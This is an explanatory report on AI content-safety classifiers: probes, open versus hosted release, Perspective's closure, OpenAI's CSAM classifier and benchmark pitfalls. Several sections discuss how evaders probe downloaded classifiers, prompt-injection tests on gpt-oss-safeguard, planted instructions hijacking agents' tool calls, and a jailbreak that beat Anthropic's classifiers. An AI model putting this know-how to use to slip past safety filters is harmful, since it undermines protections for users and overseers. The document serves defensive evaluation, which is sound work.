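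### Why a probe fits only one model

A probe is a list of weights, each applied to one particular activation. The 500th activation in one model has no connection to the 500th in another, because training arranges each model's internal states differently.

Some models also differ in width, the number of activations per layer, and a probe built for one width cannot run on a model with another. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports these widths for open models: 3,584 for one Qwen model, 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B and 5,120 for two larger Qwen models.

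Probes can fail to transfer even between models whose internal states are the same size. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and the same width. Probes moved from either model to the other had an average AUROC of 49.7 percent. AUROC is the chance that a filter scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so this result is about the same as tossing a coin.

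Moving a probe between closely related models is easier. A probe for a base model can still work on models distilled from it. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) found that probes transferred reasonably well between two very small models of the same family, except on tasks about code and language.

The relative-representations method is meant to make probes portable between unrelated models. It describes an internal state by comparing it with the same model's states for a fixed set of reference tokens (600 in one experiment), so two models can use the same kind of description even though their raw activations differ. Some probes transferred well this way, but those from Mistral did poorly on most other models. Using such a probe also requires access to the new model's internal states, which customers of a hosted model do not have.

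Publishing Claude's probe would therefore help outsiders very little, and it would reveal something about Claude's architecture. The probe has one weight for every activation in every layer, so anyone could count the weights and learn the number of layers multiplied by the width. Cunningham and colleagues withheld this kind of detail.

### What companies can share instead

Anthropic can share nearly everything else about its probes, and it has published much of it. The constitution is plain text, and the generated examples are labelled conversations that can train either a text classifier or a probe, according to the 2025 paper. The training formulas are public.

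A company with its own model could follow this recipe to train a probe. It would not need a private Claude model to label the data, because labels from the data generator worked about as well as those from a Claude classifier. It would not need much data either, since Anthropic used about a quarter of its dataset and found that more did not help.

The human attacks are more expensive to replace, since Anthropic paid $95,000 in bounties in its first programme alone. A company could train a probe without these attacks but would have trouble testing how well it resists skilled attackers.

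A shared recipe is useful to a company that runs its own model, or to a developer who has downloaded an open-weight one. It does not help a developer who uses a model through an API, because that developer can filter only text unless the company running the model offers a probe.

### Probes against text-only guards

Other researchers have found probes competitive with text classifiers, though their results are more mixed than Anthropic's. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, measured how strongly a model's internal states point in a "harmful" direction at each layer. The signal tends to rise steadily through the layers for harmful prompts and stay flat for harmless ones. Their probe, HERALD, classifies the shape of that rise, and its final classifier trains in seconds on an ordinary processor.

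Mohammad and Bayazıt tested HERALD on four open models and compared it with four text guards, which they do not name. On OLMo2-7B, it averaged an F1 of 89.3 over eight benchmarks, ahead of the best guard at 87.8. On the other three models it averaged between 84.7 and 86.3, behind that guard, so the quality of a probe depends on the model it reads. They state that HERALD beat every guard on jailbreaks with every model, but their figures show this only for OLMo2-7B.

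Probes can catch harmful content that text guards miss. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compared a probe with Llama Guard 3 on replies from two kinds of attack against two models. Llama Guard 3 flagged none of the 40 replies from either attack on either model, although at least 70 percent contained harmful content. The probe detected this harm from a single token. But the probe may have been reacting to wording more than to meaning. The researchers took 10 samples that the probe had let through, replaced the harmful question with harmless filler and kept the opening words of the reply. The probe then flagged 9 of them.

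Researchers disagree about how easily attackers could fool a probe. Anthropic argues that a model's internal states are much harder to manipulate than its final output. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) agrees that probes can often be harder to get past than text filters, but recommends using both. Cunningham and colleagues warned in 2025 that probes might do worse under direct attack because they are part of the model being attacked. Anthropic's later red teaming only partly settles the question, because the attackers faced the probe and the text classifier together.

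### Whether the savings discourage sharing

A company that runs its own model has a strong financial reason to use probes. A probe reuses work the model has already done, while a text classifier has to process every conversation again from the beginning. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe could match a separate classifier that costs 2 percent as much to run as the main model. They also retrained only the last layer of the main model as a classifier, and it did slightly better than a separate classifier that costs 25 percent as much. The retrained version cannot be shared on its own either, because it needs all the earlier layers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes the probes that Google, like Anthropic, has developed for its main model.

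Probes could also reduce demand for the kind of text classifier that is easiest to release. In Anthropic's system, the text classifier reads only about 1 exchange in 18. At that volume, a company can afford a large classifier based on a private model and has less reason to develop a small, cheap one that it could give away. Anthropic is also considering feeding the classifier's signals into how Claude writes its answers, which would tie the classifier even more closely to Claude.

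So far, though, the savings seem to have changed what companies run on their own models more than what they release. Mistral released Shieldstral seven months after Anthropic described its probe system, and Astroware released both HaloGuard models the same year. These classifiers are for developers who need a filter that works with any model, including models whose internal states they cannot see.

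## Open weights, hosted APIs and vetted access

Companies supply text and image classifiers to outside developers by releasing open weights, offering a hosted API, or limiting access to organisations they have vetted. The choice determines who reads the content, who decides when the model changes, and whether the company can take the classifier back.

| | Open weights | Hosted API | Vetted access |
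|---|---|---|---|
| Example | gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI's moderation endpoint | OpenAI's child-abuse image classifier |
| What the user receives | The model itself and a licence | Scores | Scores, once the maker approves the user |
| What the maker keeps | Often the training data | Weights and training data | Weights, training data and the choice of users |
| Who sees the content | Only the user | The user and the maker | Usually the user and the maker |
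| Who controls updates | The user | The maker | Usually the maker |
| Can the maker withdraw it? | No | Yes | Yes |

Open weights give the user the most control. A hospital that runs gpt-oss-safeguard on its own machines can check patients' messages without showing them to OpenAI, and the model stays the same until the hospital replaces it. But the hospital has to supply the hardware and notice when the model goes out of date. OpenAI releases the model with a usage policy and an Apache 2.0 licence, but it cannot see whether people who download the model follow the policy. It also cannot repair faults in the copies they already have.

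### OpenAI's moderation endpoint

The moderation endpoint accepts text and images. It returns an overall flag, plus a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. These cover harassment, hate, illicit advice, self-harm, sexual content and violence, each with one or two narrower variants, such as hate that includes a threat. The hate category covers only groups defined by traits such as race, religion or disability, so hateful remarks about other groups, such as chess players, count as harassment.

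Only six of the 13 categories work on images. If a developer sends a picture without text, the service returns a score of 0 for the other seven. A racist cartoon would get a hate score of 0 because the classifier does not check images for hate, and a developer could misread that score as a sign that the cartoon is not hateful.

OpenAI's moderation API is free, and *omni-moderation*, the model's reference page, lists limits of 250 requests a minute and 5,000 a day for free accounts, rising to 5,000 a minute for the biggest customers. The current model dates from September 2024 and is built from GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). Hosting the model lets OpenAI share the classifier's results while keeping GPT-4o's weights private.

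The endpoint's classifier can also outlast the models it guards. A developer can now ask for a reply and its moderation scores in a single request, and OpenAI's sample code for this pairs the 2024 classifier with GPT-6.2 Astra, a model released more than two years later. If the moderation step fails, the developer gets an error in place of the scores and has to decide whether to show the reply unchecked.

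The method comes from a 2022 paper by Markov and colleagues at OpenAI. *OpenAI moderation*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, credits the paper with the taxonomy, the score calibration and a training loop based on active learning. In active learning, a model's uncertainty helps decide which examples people label, as it did for ShieldGemma. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the current loop, in which OpenAI gathers real-world data with identifying details removed, selects examples, has experts label them, and generates artificial examples to fill gaps.

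Classifiers often treat the mention of a group as a sign of hate, and the artificial examples helped with this. The team wrote sentence templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap either with a group of people, which made the sentence hateful, or with an object such as a black blanket, which made it harmless. The classifier therefore had to learn to consider the insult and its target together. Adding 69,000 such examples raised an earlier version's average AU-PRC on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

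On a test set of public data, the current model's AU-PRC ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. AU-PRC depends partly on how common violations are in the test data, so the gap may overstate how much better the model detects sexual content. OpenAI reported a 42 percent improvement over the previous model on an internal test of 40 languages. Outsiders can test the classifier, but they cannot trace an error to its cause because OpenAI did not publish the training data or the labels.

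OpenAI calibrated the 2024 scores to reflect the probability of a violation and to stay more consistent from one model to the next. Consistency matters to developers whose rules depend on a particular threshold, because OpenAI can replace the model without their agreement. Developers can avoid this by requesting the dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, instead of the name that always points to the latest model, but only while OpenAI keeps the dated version running.

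### What Perspective's users depended on

The maker of a hosted classifier can change it and then close it, as happened with Perspective, the comment-scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. The service ends on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and that there is now "less demand for a standalone tool" of this kind. It stopped taking requests for access or higher limits in February 2026 and will not help users move to another service, though it says other tools have copied Perspective's approach.

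At its peak, Perspective processed 500 million requests a day. Both publishers and researchers depended on it. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 241 papers that used or studied it. Eighteen were critiques of the tool. Of the rest, 83 compared other classifiers with it, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 used it to filter the training data of language models, and 61 used it to evaluate language models.

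Many of those results depended on a model that Jigsaw retrained without numbering the versions or publishing a list of changes. In 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings used to test whether a language model will continue them offensively. The number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49 percent, with about 10,000 moving from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moving the other way. The rescoring also changed the order of 37 language models in the toxicity ranking of HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks, so a model could look safer than a rival because it was tested later.

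Jigsaw had a good reason to retrain Perspective. Slurs and coded language change, and a newspaper that moderates comments wants a classifier that recognizes the new terms. But a researcher comparing 2019 with 2023 needs to use the same version for both years. Jigsaw could have served both users by keeping old versions available under fixed names, as OpenAI has done with its dated model.

The scores were also easy to misread. Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset that was half toxic, and real discussions rarely are. Suppose a comment that scores 0.8 is four times as likely to be toxic as not in the balanced dataset. On a forum with 99 harmless comments for each toxic one, the odds fall from 4:1 to 4:99, so a comment with this score has about a 4 percent chance of being toxic. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of any text, a limit that Jigsaw left out of its published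 documentation.

Outside researchers found that Perspective scored similar text very differently across languages. *Toxic Bias* (2023) showed that it rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. In 2021, Ghosh and colleagues found that it scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. Nobody outside Jigsaw could explain these differences, because Jigsaw had not documented who labelled the training data or what instructions they had followed.

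Hartmann and colleagues argue that using Perspective throughout AI development hid its errors. Perspective tended to flag African-American English and harmless writing about gay people as toxic. A company that filtered its training data with Perspective would remove some of that writing, and its language model would learn less from it. If the company then used Perspective to grade the model, the grade would not reveal the loss. The argument is plausible, but Hartmann and colleagues did not measure the effect. They also acknowledge that Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that tools nobody can inspect may be worse.

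Once Perspective closes, nobody can check an old score or produce a new one. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore released its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. The release includes record identifiers but not the texts, which respects the original datasets' licences. Researchers can compare a new classifier with these scores, but they cannot find out how Perspective would have scored a text outside the archive.

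Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to release the model versions and labelling guidelines, and they propose ten requirements for a replacement. These include numbered versions, a stated scope, separate results for each language, and funding from several institutions, so that the replacement doesn't end if one of them leaves. Handing over a tool has a precedent, since Meta transferred Dynabench, a platform for testing language models, to the industry group MLCommons in 2022.

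They conclude that no available classifier meets the requirements for both numbered versions and a stated scope. They object that the model behind the OpenAI endpoint may change while its name stays the same, though the dated version partly answers this. For new research, they recommend open-weight classifiers with clear version numbers. With Llama Guard, ShieldGemma or gpt-oss-safeguard, a researcher would also have to archive the exact policy text, because changing the wording can change the verdict even when the weights stay the same.

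### A classifier for approved organisations

OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in images, released on 16 November 2026, is more restricted. It is free, but only organisations that apply and are approved can use it. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that applicants must have a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that receives such reports. Coop, ROOST's free review software, provides both, so a small company without a safety team can qualify. Approved organisations still send their images to OpenAI for scoring.

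Platforms have long found known abuse images by hash matching, which compares an upload with digital fingerprints of images that experts have verified. A new image has no fingerprint on file, so platforms also need classifiers that estimate whether it shows abuse. OpenAI's classifier adds a separate signal for whether an image may be AI-generated.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its new classifier would flag 48 percent fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, 100 of which showed abuse, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100. The share of correct flags would rise from 10 to about 19 percent, in line with OpenAI's statement that a flag is about twice as likely to be right. Human reviewers would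 have about 480 fewer harmless images to review.

Three early partners also reported results:

- **fal** found that reviewers confirmed 72 percent of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material.
- **invideo AI** banned a user in one out of four flagged cases.
- **SafetyKit** found that the classifier caught 90 percent of cases involving drawings or animations.

The 72 percent is precision among the most confident flags, and the 90 percent is recall on one type of image. A ban rate also depends on each company's own rules. These figures therefore do not show that the classifier worked better for one partner than for another.

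OpenAI published results by age, race and sex in a model card, a document that describes how a model was built, how well it works and where it fails. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) highlights the worst result, which is that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3 percent of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups. It therefore missed images tagged as Black about two and a half to four times as often. If the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected.

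The cause of the gap is unknown. Other organisations supplied the training data, and Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the US racial categories used for the tags do not measure physical appearance. They also note that other makers publish no model cards, so nobody can tell whether competing classifiers do better. They praise OpenAI for disclosing the gap and want it to investigate the causes and show improvement. One of them, Camille François, is the founding president of ROOST, which worked with OpenAI on the launch. Their praise is therefore not wholly independent, although the figures are OpenAI's own.

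ROOST adds that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not yet tested it on video. Its precision may also differ greatly on a platform, where abuse images are much rarer than in the tests.

### Why law and data limit open release

Most countries make it a crime to possess CSAM. OpenAI could train and test its classifier on real cases only through its partnership with NCMEC, which controls access to the images. An outside developer cannot collect similar data, and a university cannot publish a test set the way researchers published ToxicChat.

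Open weights would bring much less benefit for a CSAM classifier than for Llama Guard. A company that downloads Llama Guard can measure its errors and train it further on its own labelled messages. A company that downloaded a CSAM classifier could run it privately, but few could lawfully collect the images needed to correct a weakness such as the one OpenAI found. OpenAI also could not make people who downloaded the weights follow the conditions it sets for approved organisations, which must review each flag and report abuse.

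Some developers avoid the legal problem by combining a classifier that detects nudity with one that estimates age. Neither needs real abuse images for training, so a company could publish both more easily. But François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that this approach misses some kinds of abuse that a model trained on real cases can recognise.

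The market is small as a result. In April 2026, François and colleagues counted fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse images. The platforms that disclosed which one they used mostly named Safer, from the child-safety organisation Thorn, or Google's Content Safety API. OpenAI's guide to preventing and reporting abuse, *Build with child safety in mind*, refers developers to both.

A maker can restrict access to a classifier without seeing its customers' images. Thorn's *Proactive Solution for CSE and CSAM Detection* describes a version that Thorn offers for customers to run on their own systems, so that they share only limited data with Thorn. This gives customers some of the privacy of open weights while Thorn still chooses its customers. However, Thorn has less control over copies on other companies' machines than OpenAI has over a model on its own servers.

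### Whether publication helps evaders

The security argument for keeping a classifier's weights secret is that an evader can test attempts against a private copy, that whatever gets past the copy will get past the real product, and that the maker cannot correct copies people have already downloaded. The strength of this argument depends on what else protects the product.

Open weights help an evader, who can test as many messages as their hardware allows without anyone else knowing. On OpenAI's endpoint, they need an account, have to stay within the rate limits, and leave requests on OpenAI's servers that the company could examine. Even so, 5,000 free requests a day leave plenty of room for experiments. *Toxic Bias* also describes earlier research in which outsiders, using only the hosted service, found that people could lower Perspective's scores enough to get past moderation. Hosting therefore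 limits testing and makes it easier to notice, but does not prevent it. Vetted access is a stronger barrier, because an evader would first have to pass as an organisation that reviews and reports abuse.

An input that evades a downloaded copy of a classifier may still fail against a product that uses it. If a chat service runs Shieldstral with its default threshold and no other protection, an evader can test against an exact copy of its defence. But a service that uses gpt-oss-safeguard can write its own policy and keep it private, so the evader would have to guess the wording. A service may also add a different kind of classifier, as Anthropic does when it combines a probe with a text classifier. A company that publishes a classifier's weights should therefore avoid relying on that classifier alone to protect its own products.

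Hosting makes repairs easier in principle, because a company that finds a fault can fix it for every user at once. Users of open weights would have to hear about the fault, download a new version and test it, and some would never do so. In practice, OpenAI lists only one dated version of its current moderation model, from September 2024, although it tells developers to expect continuous upgrades.

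Secrecy alone has a poor record. Anthropic kept the weights of its first Constitutional Classifiers private, but one participant in its bounty programme still found a universal jailbreak. François and colleagues cite the broad view among computer-security specialists that relying only on hidden information does more harm than good, because attackers find weaknesses by their own means. The specialists recommend defence in depth instead.

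That argument supports publishing error rates more clearly than it supports publishing weights. François and colleagues were calling for model cards, which platforms can use to decide where to add human review or a second tool. A figure for missed images shows an evader roughly where a classifier is weak, while the weights let the evader test whether an attempt works. Someone could consistently support full disclosure of a classifier's results and oppose releasing the classifier itself, which is in effect what OpenAI did with its CSAM tool.

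Outside testing also finds faults that makers miss or do not fix. Pozzobon and colleagues discovered how far Perspective's scores had shifted, and other researchers documented its problems with German and Hindi. They did this without the weights, which shows that a hosted API allows a good deal of scrutiny, but they could not find the causes. Makers sometimes disclose faults themselves. Jigsaw's researchers reported that Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic, and Jigsaw later ran a public competition to reduce the bias. Hartmann and colleagues call that openness rare among commercial providers.

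OpenAI, for example, published tests showing weaknesses in its gpt-oss-safeguard models along with the weights. A classifier reads text from people who may want to fool it, and that text can contain instructions to the model. OpenAI trained the models to give priority to the operator's instructions in the system message, then to the application developer's, and then to the user's. The tests gave a model a rule, such as never to output a certain phrase, and then user text meant to make the model break it. The table shows the percentage of tests in which each model kept to the rule.

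| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold a phrase (rule from the system message) | 91.2 | 80.7 | 79.3 | 64.2 |
| Withhold a phrase (rule from the developer) | 90.9 | 78.9 | 66.1 | 43.9 |
| Keep a password secret (rule from the system message) | 96.5 | 100 | 94.7 | 93.0 |
| Resist an attempt to take over the reply | 78.0 | 72.8 | 63.9 | 51.2 |

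The classifiers mostly did worse than the general models OpenAI fine-tuned to make them, and the smaller one broke the developer's rule about the phrase more than half the time. Both were much better at protecting a password. OpenAI does not know why the classifiers do worse and says the question needs more research.

These tests used the models as chatbots, which OpenAI advises against, so they do not show how often hostile text would change a safety label. They still give a developer who plans to feed the model messages from strangers reason to be cautious, to prefer the larger model, and to pair it with a different kind of classifier, such as one that gives only a score. The developer can also put hostile instructions into the policy's test examples and check whether the labels stay the same. An evader can learn from the same figures that the smaller model is easier to mislead, but not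 how to mislead it.

None of this evidence measures how much more often people evade a classifier after its maker publishes the weights. The risk probably matters least for ordinary toxic comments, where a missed message does limited harm and moderators can remove it later. It matters more for CSAM, where each missed image can leave a child in danger. Outsiders could also do little to improve a published CSAM model, because they cannot lawfully hold the training data.

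For that kind of classifier, François and colleagues propose outside testing that would not require publishing the model or the data. A trusted body such as NCMEC would keep a verified set of images on a secure server, and developers would submit their classifiers to it. The body would return error rates broken down by type of image and by the children's age, sex and race, in a standard format that developers could publish. Hospitals and researchers already use similar arrangements for medical records. OpenAI has called for shared, independent tests of this kind, and ROOST has begun researching the accuracy of CSAM detection tools.

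## How well a borrowed classifier works in another product

Meta's model card for Llama Guard 3, *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, reports an F1 of 94.7 on English prompts in the company's own tests, with 5.7 percent of harmless prompts wrongly flagged. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, measured an F1 of 54.0 for the same model on ToxicChat, a public set of real chatbot questions. A developer who uses the classifier in a new product could get either result, or a worse one.

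### Why published scores are hard to compare

The main reason, as Meta acknowledges in the card, is that each classifier tends to do best on tests that match its own policy. Llama Guard 3, for example, counts specialised medical or legal advice as a violation. A toxic-language test would probably label the same text harmless, so flagging it would count as an error.

Lek and colleagues ran 12 public classifiers on the same seven datasets, at a fixed threshold of 0.5, while testing a classifier of their own. The table shows five of the 12. The first four columns are F1 scores, and the last is the share of prompts flagged in PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as how to kill a mosquito.

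| Classifier | ToxicChat | OpenAI's 2022 set | XSTest | BeaverTails (replies) | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 54.0 | 79.1 | 88.4 | 67.8 | 5.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 51.2 | 73.7 | 83.4 | 69.8 | 6.8% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 68.3 | 78.9 | 82.0 | 68.8 | 10.2% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 68.9 | 68.5 | 90.8 | 86.6 | 19.8% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 70.6 | 72.6 | 94.6 | 84.1 | 23.0% |

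The best classifier differs by column. A team that chose by ToxicChat results alone would pick WildGuard, which flags nearly a quarter of the questions like the one about the mosquito.

gpt-oss-safeguard is even harder to score because OpenAI supplies no default policy with it. The developers of a rival classifier, described in *AprielGuard* (2025), had to write their own policy before they could test it. A low score in such a test may be the fault of the policy's wording.

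Benchmark labels also contain errors. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used five language models to label a multilingual test set and kept only the items on which at least four agreed. People who labeled a sample in their own languages agreed with the models' labels only 81.6 percent of the time, so small gaps between classifiers' scores mean little. Astroware likewise attributed about half of HaloGuard's apparent errors to the benchmark labels.

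Some classifiers may also have seen the test questions during training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version judged 91.0 percent of public prompts correctly but only 33.8 percent of newly written ones, and suggests that public test data may have leaked into its training. The new prompts may also have been harder, since an NVIDIA classifier with a much lower public score fell from 64.8 to 24.1 percent. A developer can avoid this uncertainty by testing on unpublished messages.

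### One million prompts

Even a trustworthy F1 score is a poor predictor of how a filter will perform in a product where violations are rare. Suppose a chatbot receives one million prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter has a recall of 90.5 percent and a false positive rate of 4.3 percent, the benchmark results of the smaller HaloGuard 1.0 model. The filter would catch 905 harmful prompts but also flag 42,957 harmless ones, so only about 2 percent of its flags would be right. At 30 seconds per flag, people would need about 366 hours to check them all.

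If the false positive rate is 0.05 percent, the share of real traffic that Anthropic's final system refused, and recall stays the same, the filter wrongly flags about 500 prompts. About 64 percent of its flags are right, and checking them all takes about 12 hours.

The general formula is

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

where p is the share of prompts that are harmful, R is recall and F is the false positive rate. When p is small, F matters far more than R. With a false positive rate of 4.3 percent, a filter that caught all 1,000 harmful prompts would still have a precision of only 2.3 percent. For half of the flags to be right, F would have to fall to about 0.09 percent.

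A classifier can look much more precise on a benchmark than in a product, because benchmarks contain a larger share of harmful items. Cruz Filho and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones, and 99.3 percent of its flags were right. It caught 73.6 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged 4.8 percent of the harmless ones. At those rates, if 1,000 in a million prompts were harmful, it would catch 736 of them and wrongly flag about 48,000 harmless ones, so only about 1.5 percent of its flags would be right.

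A classifier may raise fewer false alarms on real traffic than these figures imply, because test designers often choose harmless prompts that look dangerous, while most users ask about ordinary things. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) therefore recommends estimating false alarms from a product's own harmless traffic and reporting precision for a range of base rates. It also suggests checking only where a mistake would have serious consequences. For example, a bank could run a check before large transfers, where fraud is more common than in routine calls, so more of its flags would be correct.

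A product that blocks messages automatically therefore needs a high threshold, while one with a second check can use a lower one. In the first example, the second check would have to process 43,862 prompts. To reach 64 percent precision without losing any of the 905 harmful prompts, it must clear about 99 percent of the false flags. This is difficult because the false flags are the harmless prompts that look most like violations, and a second classifier with similar training may make the same mistakes.

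### New policies

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, tested whether classifiers can apply rules they have never seen. The researchers used language models to write 1,000 conversations, averaging about 13 turns, and three policies for each. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with more than 90 percent of the labels.

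The easiest policies have about 16 independent rules. The middle ones have about 29, including exceptions and conditions. For example, one rule requires a chatbot to say that its guidance is not legal advice, but if the user has an urgent deadline, the chatbot must instead tell the user to wait for legal clearance. The hardest policies express similar rules through invented concepts, so a model cannot rely on what it already knows about safety.

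The table shows how often each model identified exactly the rules that a conversation broke, usually about six.

| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
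| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

A product that only needs to know whether a conversation broke any rule should see better results, but giving gpt-oss-safeguard a long policy full of exceptions is risky, given its drop from 38.6 to 2.0 percent. Checking one rule at a time recovered most of the loss, but it takes about 29 requests per conversation. The researchers had also already matched each rule with the exceptions that affect it, which a developer would have to do themselves.

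Some classifiers that accept a written policy make limited use of it. *LPG* (2026), which presents a competing classifier, reports a test that deleted from each policy only the rules a conversation had broken, so the right answer became "safe". DynaGuard, a classifier designed to read custom policies, changed its answer in only 36 percent of cases. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, did so in 64 percent, or 82 percent when it reasoned first. A developer can run the same test on any policy-reading classifier in an afternoon.

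### Other languages

*Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) tested several classifiers on 100 plainly harmful prompts in six languages. The paper reports F1 scores, which can be converted to the number of prompts caught because every prompt is harmful. The smallest Llama Guard 3 caught 98 in English, 88 in Hindi and 61 in Bengali. The 8-billion-parameter version caught 98, 93 and 91 in the same three languages. ShieldGemma's smallest version caught 52 in English and 35 in Bengali. The prompts are easy to classify, and none are harmless, so the test cannot show whether a classifier flags everything in an unfamiliar language.

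Borrowed classifiers do worse in larger tests. In *CultureGuard* (2025), which introduces its own multilingual classifier, Llama Guard 3 averaged an F1 of 71.8 on prompts and 60.5 on responses across languages, and Llama Guard 4 averaged 67.5 and 57.8. A general Llama model with 3 billion parameters and no special safety training beat both, with 78.1 and 71.3. The general model's prompt included the test's own instructions, so part of its lead probably comes from having been given the policy. A developer with an unusual policy therefore has reason to include a general model in any comparison.

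Most multilingual tests are translations of English ones, and translation can lose slang and local references. Zhao and colleagues avoided this loss by taking rules from 17 regional AI regulations and writing the test items directly in each language.

### Long documents and conversations

Developers train most classifiers on short messages. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 13 open classifiers, two of them in both strict and loose modes, on short harmful passages hidden in harmless Wikipedia text. The texts ranged from about 250 to 32,000 words, and average recall fell by about 50 percentage points between the shortest and the longest.

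| Recall (%) | 250 words | 1,000 words | 4,000 words | 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B, strict) | 87.9 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 33.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 14.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 55.5 | 25.1 | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 41.5 | 21.6 | 6.7 | 0.0 |

Llama Guard 3 loses almost half its recall by 1,000 words. Chen and colleagues found that recall fell by 51 points when they padded other long texts with harmless material, but by only 18 points when they used copies of the harmful passage. The main problem is therefore dilution, meaning that the harmful part is a small share of what the classifier reads. Dilution also occurred in long conversations, where filler from real chats lowered the average recall of six classifiers from 68.7 to 27.3 percent.

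A developer can recover much of this loss without training by cutting the text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, classifying each one, and flagging the whole text if any piece is unsafe. This raised Llama Guard 3's F1 from 50.0 to 77.4 when the piece size was adjusted to the length of the text. Qwen3Guard, which already scored well, gained about 5 points.

However, every extra piece is another chance for a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, it will flag 47 percent of harmless documents split into 64 pieces. The Wikipedia test probably understates this risk, because the researchers had removed any filler that a group of classifiers flagged. Splitting a document can also separate the parts of a request that is harmful only as a whole.

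### Agents' tool calls

An AI agent's action can be dangerous even if its text looks harmless. For example, a money transfer the user requested is fine, but the same transfer is theft if the instruction came from a web page. A classifier therefore has to compare the action with everything that came before it.

Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, labelled individual tool calls from three existing collections of agent records. In AgentHarm, where the user asks for something harmful, Llama Guard 3 caught 81 percent of the unsafe calls and Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version caught 85 percent. The other two collections include attacks in which someone plants instructions for the agent. In those collections, Llama Guard 3 caught 15 and 22 percent of the unsafe calls, and Qwen3Guard caught 8 and 2 percent.

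These classifiers transfer well when the danger is in the user's request, which they were trained to recognise, and badly when it is in the agent's situation. Meta trained Llama Guard 3 on tool calls, but only for search and running code. The team's own classifier caught 89 to 97 percent across the three collections, though its training data included other parts of one of them.

### What adopters change

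The cheapest way to adapt a borrowed classifier is to rewrite its policy. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a system that sends each prompt for a coding agent to gpt-oss-safeguard-20b before the agent sees it, to stop confidential information from leaking. An administrator only has to edit a policy file. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) tested different wordings of such rules and found that stating the boundaries explicitly improved detection and reduced false alarms. Its 1.43 million requests cost about $944, so even a small company can afford to compare several drafts. The researchers designed the later comparisons after seeing earlier results and reused some test data, so it is clearer that explicit boundaries help than how much they help.

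That study summarises performance as recall minus the false positive rate, a measure that doesn't depend on how common violations are. This number alone is a poor basis for choosing a filter, because in the million-prompt example it is 0.86 for the filter with 2 percent precision and 0.90 for the one with 64 percent.

Thresholds often need more adjustment than developers expect. On ToxicChat, Lek and colleagues reported an AU-PRC of 90.5 for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, but an F1 of only 69.0 at the default threshold. The classifier ranks messages well, but 0.5 is the wrong threshold for that test. A developer could run the classifier on 20,000 ordinary messages, for example, have people check the highest-scoring ones, and set the threshold so that only 10 harmless messages score above it, which gives a false positive rate of 0.05 percent. A small sample cannot establish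 such a low rate. Even if a classifier flags none of 6,000 harmless messages, the developer can be only 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 0.05 percent. Measuring recall requires a separate set of real violations.

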